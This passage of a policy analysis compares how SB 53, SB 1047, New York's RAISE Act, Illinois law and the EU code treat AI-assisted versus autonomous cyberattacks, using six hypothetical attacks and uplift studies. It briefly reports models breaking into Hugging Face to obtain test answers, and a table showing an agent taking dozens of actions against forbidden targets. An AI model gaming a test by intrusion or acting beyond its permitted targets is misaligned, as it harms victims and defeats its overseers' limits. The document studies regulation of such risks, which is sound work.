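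Arnold and Llerena would go further by having companies report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, along with other events that would change what governments know about the risks. Their examples include unexpected behaviour, security failures, and signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking. They would also let an agency adjust the rules as it learns, and investigate when a report leaves gaps. Under their proposal, a campaign in which a gang closely supervised the AI could be reportable if it revealed a new level of hacking ability. It is the only one of these proposals that would clearly cover human uplift, and it would do so through incident reporting, without changing the definition of catastrophic risk.

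Governor Newsom has concentrated on outside checks and emergency powers. His executive order of 18 September revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). It asked experts to consider independent audits and an emergency shutoff for frontier models, but did not yet require a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) named the four experts and described the idea of placing independent reviewers inside AI companies to verify their safety frameworks.

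Neither idea would alter the oversight condition. A shutoff is meant for a model that has gone out of control, so it does little about a hacker who fully controls one. Reviewers could examine help to hackers, but if their job is to verify the frameworks that SB 53 requires, they will start from the law's definition of catastrophic risk and miss the same cases. The state's November recommendation to expand incident reporting could help more if California also counts attacks that people direct, rather than only lowering the amount of harm required.

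Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law's annual review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so changing the oversight condition will take a new bill. None was pending on 5 December 2026, because the legislature's two-year session had ended on 30 November and the next was due to open on 7 December. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November, as The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress* reported, so someone else will probably have to write the bill.

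## The same choice in New York, Illinois and the European Union

A new California bill would change the oversight condition only in that state. New York and Illinois have copied the condition into their own laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union (EU) code of practice for AI companies instead covers both help to human hackers and attacks that a model carries out by itself.

### New York's first version

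New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, about three months before SB 53 got its final wording. The New York State Senate press release *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* described the act as requiring plans against "automated crime, bioweapons and other widespread harm", with hacking included under automated crime.

The act borrowed SB 1047's term "critical harm", which here meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that passed, listed two ways such a harm could come about. One was "the creation or use" of a CBRN weapon, with no requirement that the model's help be expert. The other was conduct by a model that met both of these conditions:

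- the model "acts with no meaningful human intervention";
- the conduct would, if a human did it, be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or amount to "solicitation or aiding and abetting" of one.

The text did not mention cyberattacks, but the most destructive ones would have qualified, because New York's penal law makes it a crime to intentionally alter or destroy someone else's data without permission.

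The words on aiding a crime mostly don't cover a model that helps a human hacker, although they appear to. The model had to meet both conditions, so its help had to come without meaningful human intervention. A hacker who asks for a piece of code, tries it and asks for corrections is intervening repeatedly, so ordinary help of this kind would have fallen outside the definition.

However, a hacker can direct an attack closely without having directed the model's help. Suppose he tells a model to prepare everything he needs to break into a bank, goes to bed, and uses the tools to carry out the attack himself the next day. Nobody intervened while the model was preparing the tools, and a human who did the same work would probably be aiding a crime. The June text arguably covered this case, though a developer could have answered that the first order was a meaningful intervention, or that nobody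 can show a model meant to help, which was already a difficulty with SB 1047's similar clause. SB 53 does not cover it, because the model never engaged in a cyberattack.

The aiding clause applied more clearly to a model that helped without being asked. If a company told an agent to raise money and the agent decided to sell stolen passwords to a ransomware gang, humans would have carried out the attack, but the sale would have been the agent's own conduct. The June text was therefore still about models acting on their own initiative, including when they helped a criminal.

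New York also required only the absence of human intervention, while SB 53 requires the absence of human oversight, intervention and supervision. A hacker who only watches a model carry out an attack is supervising it but not intervening, so the attack would probably have counted in New York but probably does not count in California.

New York's bill had the phrase "no meaningful" before SB 53 did. California's drafters may have taken it from that bill, but the only evidence is the dates.

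### Misuse in the June text

The June text covered misuse by people more fully in the duties it set for developers than in its definition of critical harm. Developers had to describe how they would test whether a model "could be misused" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, and how they would protect it against misuse by "sophisticated actors". They also had to report "unauthorized use of a frontier model" within 72 hours if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk.

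That reporting duty might have applied to GTG-1002, the espionage group that used Claude in 2025. The group's operators approved the main steps, so their attacks would probably not have counted as critical harm, however large the losses. But the campaign showed that Claude could work for hours inside a network without direction, which is evidence that an unsupervised attack had become more likely. If use that breaks a company's terms is "unauthorized", Anthropic would have had to report the campaign. The act did not define "unauthorized", and a company could have argued that it meant only access without permission.

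Another sentence made the developer responsible for harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor" only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. This limit mattered mainly for weapons, and it did not make supervised hacking a critical harm.

### New York's amended version

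The June text became law on 19 December 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The legislature soon replaced it with a new text, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026).

The new text of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts SB 53's cyber wording in full, so a cyberattack counts only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Help with a CBRN weapon must now be "expert-level", as in California. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls the two states' definitions of catastrophic risk "identical".

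For hacking, the amendment removed more than it added. New York's law now names cyberattacks and includes California's entry on models that evade control, which has no oversight condition. But it dropped the clause on aiding a crime, which the argument about the hacker who went to bed relied on. The hacker who watches all night is now probably outside the definition too. New York also replaced its list of safety incidents with SB 53's four categories, so "unauthorized use" no longer triggers a report by itself.

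Two provisions still make New York's law somewhat stronger than California's. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it did. A company therefore has less excuse than in California to wait until it is sure that nobody supervised the attack. Hours of rapid commands with no input from the customer might be enough to form that belief.

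The other provision lets a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services make rules. The office may consider further reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency and fit the law's purpose. Without new legislation, it could perhaps require companies to report serious attacks that people directed. Developers would probably object that the law's purpose is to deal with catastrophic risk, as the law defines it. From 2028 the office must also publish an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the law, and it could recommend a different definition of catastrophic risk.

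### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. The Daily Herald reported that it was modelled on the California and New York laws. Its definition of catastrophic risk, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, matches California's word for word, including the harm threshold and the exceptions. A cyberattack counts only if it is "conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", while "expert-level assistance" is enough for a CBRN weapon. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the definition "virtually identical" to the other two states' definitions. The three laws do not differ in how they treat autonomy and assistance.

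Unlike California, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, to check whether they have complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency. An auditor could catch a company that ignores its own tests for autonomous attacks. But those rules concern catastrophic risk, so the auditor doesn't have to examine how much a model helps a hacker who stays in charge, unless the company's framework covers that. Illinois also requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. From 2029, the state's emergency agency must publish an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the act.

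### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly the large-scale dangers from such models' abilities. Independent experts wrote a code of practice, published in July 2025, that sets out one way to meet this duty. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of that code, names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

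The cyber entry covers risks from "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". A model can create this risk by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which describes help to novices, or by "significantly increasing the potential impact" of offensive operations, which covers help to people who are already skilled. The examples include finding software flaws, writing code to exploit them, "operational use" and "attack scaling".

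The entry doesn't depend on how closely a person supervises the model. A model helps to enable an attack if a gang uses it to plan the attack and approves every command, and it does so even more directly if the gang gives one order and leaves.

The word "enabling" suggests that a model is helping someone, so it doesn't quite fit an attack that nobody ordered. The code covers such attacks under loss of control, which includes risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A model that breaks out of a test and attacks another company belongs there. The two entries therefore cover both models that help human attackers and models that act on their own.

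The code lists a model's ability to operate autonomously and the "level of human oversight" among the things that can create or increase a systemic risk. A company would therefore treat weak oversight as a reason to expect more danger, whereas an attacker's close oversight can take a cyberattack out of SB 53's definition.

The European experts also treated hacking and weapons alike. The CBRN entry uses almost the same test as the cyber entry, namely whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or increases the impact they can achieve, and it does not require the help to be expert. The cyber entry covers only attacks that are both large-scale and sophisticated, and the code gives no figure for either. A company could reasonably leave out a model's help with a crude fraud against one small firm.

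### What signatories must do

The code is voluntary, but companies must still meet their duties under the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) states that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, have confirmed the code as an adequate way to show compliance. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and DeepSeek are not listed as signatories. A company that does not sign must show compliance in another way, and it would probably struggle to justify ignoring the risk that its models help hackers, since the code names that risk.

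The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for new models since August 2026 and can enforce them for older models from August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). For companies that have signed the code, the Commission has announced that it will focus on checking whether they follow it.

A signatory to the code must first write scenarios of how its model could contribute to a large cyberattack, then test the model and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. The code's examples of tests include human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with a model's help. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenarios. This matters for hacking because a skilled criminal will get more from a model than a tester who asks it a few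 questions.

The company must also define measurable levels of risk based on what the model can do, including at least one level the model has not reached. Google's 2025 threshold for models that could "significantly assist" with high-impact cyberattacks is this kind of level. The company must not go ahead with the model as it stands unless it can judge the risk acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict the release or withhold the model, and then assess the risk again. The safeguards must hold up against jailbreaks and retraining, and the company must normally send the AI Office a report on all this by the time the model goes on the market.

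The incident reporting rules also apply whether or not a person was supervising the model. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, expressly including cyberattacks, within five days of learning that its model was involved, or within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. This duty applies even if the model led to the incident only indirectly, or if the company only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that it did.

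| Text | An attack the model carries out unsupervised | Help to a hacker who stays in charge | Help with a CBRN weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Counts if it would be a listed kind of crime | Counts at most if the model prepared the help without human intervention | Counts if the developer's use, storage or release of the model materially enabled the harm |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Counts | Does not count | Counts if it is expert-level |
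| EU code | Counts | Counts if it significantly helps large, sophisticated attacks | Counts on nearly the same test as help with hacking |

### The effect of copying

From 1 January 2027, all three main state laws on frontier AI will reflect the choice California made in September 2025. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that the three states also define critical safety incidents in the same way. The doubts about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion would therefore also arise in New York and Illinois if the same thing happened there next year.

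New York's amendment seems to have aimed at uniformity, so the shared choice should not be counted as three legislatures separately deciding that help to hackers should not matter. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes how the amendment also adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Pritzker presented the Illinois law as a step towards national rules while Congress fails to act. Uniform definitions let a company write one framework for all three states, but New York gave up a slightly broader rule on hacking to get them.

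The copying also makes the wording harder to correct. If California removed the oversight condition, the other two laws would still contain it, and companies could fairly complain about having to work with two definitions. Courts in the three states might also disagree about what "meaningful" requires, since a ruling in one state does not bind the others.

Developers covered by both the state laws and the EU's, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have to assess more than the states require. If they follow the code, they must examine how much the models they offer in Europe help human hackers, even though the American definition doesn't require this. They must also examine what those models could do after a single order and whether the models might attack without any order.

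It does affect who learns the results. The full report goes to the AI Office in Brussels, and the code requires companies to publish only summaries, where necessary. Arnold and Llerena noted that the AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements, but an agreement with the US federal government would not necessarily get the information to state officials in California or New York. The EU's rules also presumably do not apply to a model that a company never offers in Europe, such as one it uses only inside its American offices. The state laws may be the only ones that require an assessment of such a model, and they do not require it to cover how much the model would help a hacker who stays in charge.

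## Six attacks tested against five definitions

This section compares five texts by applying each to the same six attacks: SB 1047 as passed, SB 53's draft of July 2025, SB 53 as enacted, New York's RAISE Act as first passed in June 2025, and the EU code. The results for SB 53 as enacted also hold for New York's amended law and the Illinois law, which use the same wording.

The six attacks are imaginary:

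1. Power grid: a foreign state's hacking team asks a model to find flaws in the software that runs a power grid and to write attack code for it. The model works alone for a day on copies of the software. People then launch every step of the attack themselves.
2. Five approvals: a gang sets an agent to attack many ordinary companies and destroy their data. The agent works for days and stops five times for a decision.
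3. One order: a man orders an agent to wreck a retailer's computer systems, leaves, and never checks on it.
4. No order: an agent that is doing other work destroys another company's data. Nobody told it to attack anyone, and nobody is watching.
5. Self-spreading malware: a gang asks a model for a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and names no target. The model writes it in a day without further direction. People release the program, which runs without the model.
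6. Water system: a novice asks a model how to attack a city's water system. He follows its guidance one step at a time and reports back after each step.

Each attack does $2 billion of property damage in a single incident, more than any of the American texts requires. The model is large enough for every text to apply, its help is material, and the attackers could not have got the same help from public sources. The target is always in the territory that the law protects. The model hides nothing from its developer, except in the attack that nobody ordered. Under these assumptions, the result depends on how each text describes the model's role and, in some texts, on the kind of target.

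| Attack | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted | RAISE Act as first passed | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Power grid | Arguable, probably covered | Covered | Not covered | Arguable, probably not | Covered |
| 2. Five approvals | Arguable, probably covered | Covered | Arguable, probably not | Arguable, probably not | Covered |
| 3. One order | Covered | Covered | Arguable, probably covered | Arguable, probably covered | Covered |
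| 4. No order | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 5. Self-spreading malware | Arguable, probably not | Covered | Not covered | Arguable, probably not | Covered |
| 6. Water system | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Arguable, probably covered |

For the American texts, an attack is "covered" if it fits the definition of catastrophic risk or critical harm. The EU code has no such definition, so an attack is "covered" there if a company following the code must examine the risk of that kind of attack.

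### Tools that a model makes and people use

SB 1047 probably covers the power grid attack, because attack code written for a particular piece of critical infrastructure probably counts as "precise instructions". The bill's opening findings support this reading. In them, the California Legislature warns that AI could help people create "weapons with cyber-offensive capabilities", which describes attack code better than it describes a written manual.

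SB 1047 is harder to apply to the self-spreading malware, because the gang did not name critical infrastructure as its target. California could argue that a program built to spread everywhere will reach hospitals and ports, and that the gang and the model both had reason to expect this.

If that failed, the state could try two other entries in the bill. The model may have aided a crime with limited human oversight, since it wrote the program by itself, but it would be hard to show that the model intended to help. The catch-all for "other grave harms" probably does not extend to purely commercial losses. The bill therefore probably does not cover this attack, but it would be much more likely to cover a version that shut down hospitals.

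New York's June text could cover both attacks on the ground that the model aided a crime while working for a day without human intervention. The model's intent would again be hard to show, and a court could treat the decisions people made to order the work and use the results as meaningful intervention.

New York's law adds a further obstacle when "an intervening human actor" inflicts the harm. In AGORA's copy, that person's conduct must have been "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of the developer's activities". Companies have reported enough misuse that some criminal hacking with their models is foreseeable, but a foreign state's attack on a power grid is much harder to call a probable consequence of releasing a model. The test applies only when a person inflicts the harm, so it would not protect the developer of an agent that attacked without an order. The Future of Privacy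 Forum describes it too broadly, as a general requirement of the act.

SB 53 as enacted excludes both attacks more clearly. Finding flaws in copies of software and writing a program are not cyberattacks, even when a model does them unsupervised. The model took no part in the attacks themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, reads the law the same way in its paper *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), which summarises the entry as "autonomous criminal activity such as cyberattacks".

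### Agents that a person starts

The victims in the five-approvals attack are ordinary companies, so SB 1047's clause on critical infrastructure probably does not apply. The bill's clause on other crimes applies to any target, but it requires the agent to have acted with "limited" human oversight. Five decisions over several days seem like limited oversight. A developer could argue that the amount of oversight depends on what people decided rather than how often, and that a gang which chose every victim had a lot of control. The ordinary meaning of "limited" still favours coverage, because a person can make important decisions and leave nearly everything else to the agent.

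The same five decisions probably put the attack outside SB 53 as enacted, which covers such an attack only if there was no meaningful oversight at all. The closest real case is GTG-1002, the group whose operators made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each attack. In *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the law firm Paul, Weiss described the operators' engagement and supervision as "minimal", but also described them as making decisions "at key junctures". California could quote "minimal" to argue that the supervision was not meaningful, and a developer could quote "at key junctures" to argue that it was.

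The content of the five decisions would therefore matter more than their number, and the attack could still count if the gang approved each one without reviewing it.

New York's June text leads to nearly the same result. It covers the attack a little more easily, because a gang member who only reads the agent's reports between approvals is not intervening. But the developer might also invoke the rule on intervening human actors by arguing that the gang inflicted the harm through the agent.

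The assumption that all the damage comes from a single incident matters a great deal for this attack under SB 53 as enacted, because a court might otherwise treat the attack on each company as a separate incident. The definition in New York's June text does not mention incidents, and SB 1047's cyber clause covers "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks".

Whether the one-order attack qualifies is arguable under SB 53 as enacted and New York's June text, because neither specifies whether an order counts as meaningful oversight. The order probably doesn't count, since the man had left before the attack began. A developer's best reply is that the man chose the victim and the goal, the most important decisions in the attack. SB 1047 avoids the problem because its definition covers attacks with limited oversight, and one order is limited oversight even if it is meaningful.

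### A novice and the word "sophisticated"

The EU code's entry on cyber offence concerns "large-scale sophisticated" attacks. An attack that does $2 billion of damage to a city's water system is large-scale, but a company might say that it is not sophisticated if a beginner carried it out by following instructions.

The glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) weakens that reply. In it, whatever follows "including", or another form of the word, is "the minimum required". The cyber entry "includes" significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors, so a company cannot treat help to beginners as optional.

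The company could still argue that the code refers only to barriers to sophisticated attacks. The glossary does not define "sophisticated", but it describes the non-state attackers against whom companies must protect their models as roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. If a model lets a novice do what would otherwise take such a team, it has lowered the barriers to a sophisticated attack. If the water system was so badly protected that anyone could have broken in, the attack was crude, but then the model's help would hardly have been material. Since the scenario assumes material help, the code probably covers it.

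The code's reporting rules would apply in any case. Besides the deadlines for cyberattacks and disrupted infrastructure, a signatory must report serious harm to property within 15 days if its model directly or indirectly led to the harm. None of these rules requires the attack to be sophisticated.

The American definitions give clearer results for the water system attack. SB 1047 covers it because step-by-step guidance against a water system is the most obvious example of precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure. New York's text does not cover it, because the novice directs the model again each time he reports back and asks what to do next. SB 53 as enacted excludes it because the model only advises.

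### NotPetya: billions in damage without AI

People have already done this much damage with self-spreading malware, without using a frontier model. On 27 June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that looked like ransomware but was built to paralyse the computers of Ukrainian banks, firms and government bodies. It entered through tax software that companies in Ukraine commonly used, then spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), published on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, estimates the damage at $10 billion.

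People built NotPetya and chose its target. In October 2020 a US grand jury charged six Russian intelligence officers over that attack and others, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive*. The indictment accuses four of them of developing parts of NotPetya. According to the indictment, three victims alone lost nearly $1 billion.

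*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) collects the costs that eight listed companies reported. Merck lost about $670 million in 2017, FedEx $400 million and the shipping company Maersk $300 million. The eight together lost about $1.8 billion, and their customers lost another $7.3 billion by a conservative estimate.

SB 53 counts property damage, but some of these losses were of other kinds. Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, but its total also includes lost revenue. At Nuance, which transcribes dictation for hospitals, $68 million of the $92 million was lost revenue and $24 million went on restoring systems. The customers' losses were lost profits, so they probably would not count at all.

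SecurityWeek's *Court Rules in Favor of Merck in $1.4 Billion Insurance Claim* reports that Merck claimed $1.4 billion under the "all risks" part of its property insurance and that a New Jersey appeals court ruled in its favour. The court's summary, New Jersey Courts' *Merck & Co., Inc., et al. vs. ACE*, lists more than 40,000 infected machines. But property policies can cover lost business as well as damaged equipment, so the claim does not show that Merck alone would have met SB 53's threshold.

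NotPetya as a whole probably did meet the threshold of $1 billion in property damage. The eight companies' figures leave out Ukrainian victims. The security company ESET placed 80% of the damage in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). If more than a tenth of the estimated $10 billion in total damage was to computers and data, the property damage exceeded $1 billion. This would have been easier to show under the July draft and New York's June text, because they count damage to "rights in money or property", a description that fits lost income better.

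Suppose a frontier model had written NotPetya for the same officers. The attack would fall outside SB 53's enacted definition, even though Crosignani and colleagues describe the program as spreading from network to network "without human intervention". The oversight condition in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to what a frontier model does, and NotPetya was not a model. The July draft would cover the attack because the model had assisted.

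SB 1047 would have been hard to apply to NotPetya for a different reason. The officers did intend to hit critical infrastructure, but it was in Ukraine, and the bill counts only infrastructure whose loss would have a debilitating effect in California. The EU code would require a company to consider an attack like this one because it covers risks with a significant impact on the European market, and NotPetya hit large companies in Denmark and Germany.

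### What each wording leaves out

Applied to the six attacks, the wordings leave out the following:

- SB 1047 as passed probably leaves out malware that a model writes for no particular target. It also leaves out attacks that people closely direct against ordinary companies, unless the catch-all applies.
- SB 53's July draft leaves out none of the six.
- SB 53 as enacted leaves out attacks in which the model only supplies tools or advice, and probably those in which people make real decisions while an agent works.
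- The RAISE Act as first passed leaves out advice that a person keeps asking for. It probably also leaves out tools that people then use themselves, and agents whose main steps people approve.
- The EU code probably leaves out none of the six, although it does leave out attacks that are small or crude.

The number of attacks each text covers depends on how courts would decide the doubtful cases. The next table gives three counts for each text: with every doubtful case excluded, with each decided the way that seems more likely, and with every doubtful case included.

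| Text | Doubtful cases excluded | More likely result | Doubtful cases included |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| EU code | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| SB 1047 as passed | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| RAISE Act as first passed | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| SB 53 as enacted | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The July draft is the broadest of these texts. Its words "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", as reported by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, do not require that the help be precise, that the attack be sophisticated, that the target be of a particular kind, or that no human be involved. The draft never became law, so the EU code is the broadest text in operation today.

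SB 53 as enacted leaves out most of the six attacks. Changes to its cyber entry between July and September 2025 removed the power grid, malware and water system attacks from the definition, and probably the five-approvals attack as well. On the more likely readings, New York's June text covers no more of the attacks than SB 53 does. However, its clause on aiding a crime gave prosecutors an argument, unavailable under SB 53, that the power grid and malware attacks were covered.

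These counts weight the six attacks equally, but real attackers will use some more often than others. The 2025 and 2026 campaigns in which people used agents mostly resemble the five-approvals and one-order attacks. For those two, the result under SB 53 depends on the word "meaningful", which the law does not define.

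## Should help to human hackers count? The arguments and the evidence

SB 53 leaves out most of the ways a model can help a human hacker. This omission is a fault only if such help belongs in a law about catastrophes. The legislature never explained why it took the word "assist" out of the bill, and the bill's opponents gave only some of the possible reasons. The other reasons have to come from what AI companies and researchers have written about hacking in general.

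### Defenders need the same help

Security teams look for flaws in their own networks using much the same methods as intruders. Many companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and find weaknesses. If a law classed help with hacking as a catastrophic danger, AI companies might refuse that help to everyone. Defenders could then lose more than attackers, who can switch to a model without safeguards.

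Nobody seems to have defended SB 53's wording on this ground, so the argument is a reconstruction, but its premise has good support. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that advanced models should help defenders deal with vulnerabilities "before attackers do". According to the California State Assembly paper for the August hearing, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 and gave it first to selected organisations so that they could repair critical software. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing and found that 95 percent had used AI models for it in the past year. They recruited respondents through security communities and personal contacts, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

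But under SB 53, a company that had to assess how much its model helps hackers could still sell the model to defenders. The argument would have been much stronger against SB 1047, which barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Against SB 53, it amounts to a worry that companies will become too cautious if they have to publish alarming assessments.

Chemists and vaccine researchers also need the knowledge that weapon makers need, but SB 53 still counts expert-level help with weapons. Hacking may differ in degree, though, because a software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cites "automated cyber-defense" as a reason not to demand the strictest protection for the weights of a model that could greatly assist cyberattacks. For models that could help with CBRN weapons, it cites the difficulty of building defences,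 yet it recommends the same level of security for both kinds of model.

### Ordinary tools help hackers too

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies made this argument when they objected to the word "assist" in July 2025. It is also hard to prove how much a particular model helps a hacker. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by the research organisation RAND that mostly found no statistically significant effect. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who work on such trials, identifies problems of method at every stage, from design to interpretation.

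SB 53's exclusions and harm threshold already address most of the Chamber's complaint. For example, a code editor that corrects a hacker's spelling does not materially contribute to the damage.

The difficulty of proving that AI helps human hackers is a weak reason to leave such help out of a law meant to gather evidence. Help with biological weapons is at least as hard to measure, since no trial can let its participants make and release one. Aguirre and colleagues responded to their own uncertain results by recommending that regulators require developers to report how much uplift their models might provide.

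### Criminal law already covers human hackers

Another reconstructed argument is that a legislature could reasonably reserve a new law for cases that existing laws do not reach. Breaking into computers, extortion and theft are already crimes, so prosecutors have someone to charge when a person runs an attack. But if a model attacks a company that nobody told it to attack, there may be no one who meant any harm.

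The fact that hacking is already a crime does not explain why SB 53 treats weapons differently. Releasing a nerve agent is also a crime, and the law still counts a model's help with it. Prosecution also comes late, and the attacker may never stand trial. A US grand jury charged the six Russian officers over NotPetya more than three years after the attack, and Russia is very unlikely to hand them over. Even from a successful prosecution, the state would learn little about what the next model can do, which is the kind of information SB 53 collects from developers.

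### Unsupervised attacks are the new danger

The Chamber's coalition also wanted the bill to focus on risks specific to advanced AI. People have attacked computers for decades, but until recently no software could choose a target, work out how to break in and adapt when something went wrong. The Hugging Face intrusion made this argument more persuasive than it was in 2025.

Some safety documents similarly prioritize autonomy. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that companies can adapt to the California and EU rules, has one risk level for hacking. A model reaches that level if it "could autonomously execute damaging cyberattacks" at no more than the cost of human experts. But a note in the template refers developers to material for adding levels based on uplift to human hackers.

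Human hackers can also do new things with a model's help, so novelty is not a good reason for leaving them out. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only "net new" dangers, meaning outcomes that people could not bring about with the tools of about 2021 "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". If a model lets a small gang do what only a state could do before, the danger is new by this standard even if the gang supervises every step.

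A better version of the argument is that a human attacker can be deterred or bargained with, while an unsupervised model may continue. That is a good reason to count unsupervised attacks, but it does not justify ignoring attacks in which AI helps human hackers.

### The case for counting help

A catastrophic attack usually needs someone with a reason to carry it out. States want to cripple their enemies and criminals want money, so they choose targets where an attack will do serious harm. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so to get the answers to a test, and they did modest damage. An unsupervised model could do far worse by accident, but people have much stronger motives to do a billion dollars' worth of damage. A definition that mostly ignores attacks directed by humans therefore leaves out the attackers with the clearest motives.

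Companies that write about cyber risk also often start with how AI could help human attackers. Google DeepMind describes its cyber category as the risk of models "assisting in the development, preparation, and/or execution of a cyber attack", and "assisting" is close to the word California deleted. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to identify which stages of an attack hold human attackers back and where AI could help them get past those stages. Neither offered this as a criticism of SB 53. Among the researchers, Aguirre and colleagues came closest to criticizing the law on this point by asking for mandatory reports on uplift.

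The other argument for counting help to human hackers is that human supervision does not make an attack less harmful. A payment network that loses its records suffers the same damage whether or not a gang supervised the attack. This argument is a reconstruction, but it follows from the purpose of the harm threshold, which is to measure what happened to the victims. A person in charge might still stop an attack before the damage spreads too far, for example to keep a ransom negotiation going. But that depends on what the attacker wants, and NotPetya's creators wanted destruction.

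Human direction may even make attacks worse if people can get a model past obstacles that would otherwise stop it, a possibility researchers have tested.

### How much models help people

Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND ran its trial for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The 157 participants attempted "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which a person proves a break-in by finding a hidden piece of text. Only half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges formed three chains, each imitating a complete attack.

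Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for technically trained participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Most of these differences could have been due to chance. The trial divided 157 people by both skill and access to AI, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Safeguards also limited the help participants received, as half of those with AI had requests refused.

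A contest run by the training company Hack The Box suggests a different pattern. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, but less skilled teams did worse with it, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). The contest pitted 120 teams using AI agents against 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges over 72 hours, and the teams with agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. Teams registered either as human-only or as using AI, so the two groups may have differed in ability from the start.

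The experiment by Yu and colleagues, published in November 2026, is the most useful for judging SB 53 because it also tested the agent without a person. The researchers paired 40 people by experience and randomly gave one of each pair a coding agent running a cheap Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical practice network. Part of the network faced the internet, and the rest sat behind it and was harder to reach. Experts scored each proven weakness by severity.

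| | People alone (20) | People with the agent (20) | The agent alone (1 run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of weaknesses proven | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Proved a weakness in the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Average number of actions against forbidden targets | 0.4 | 25 | 73 |

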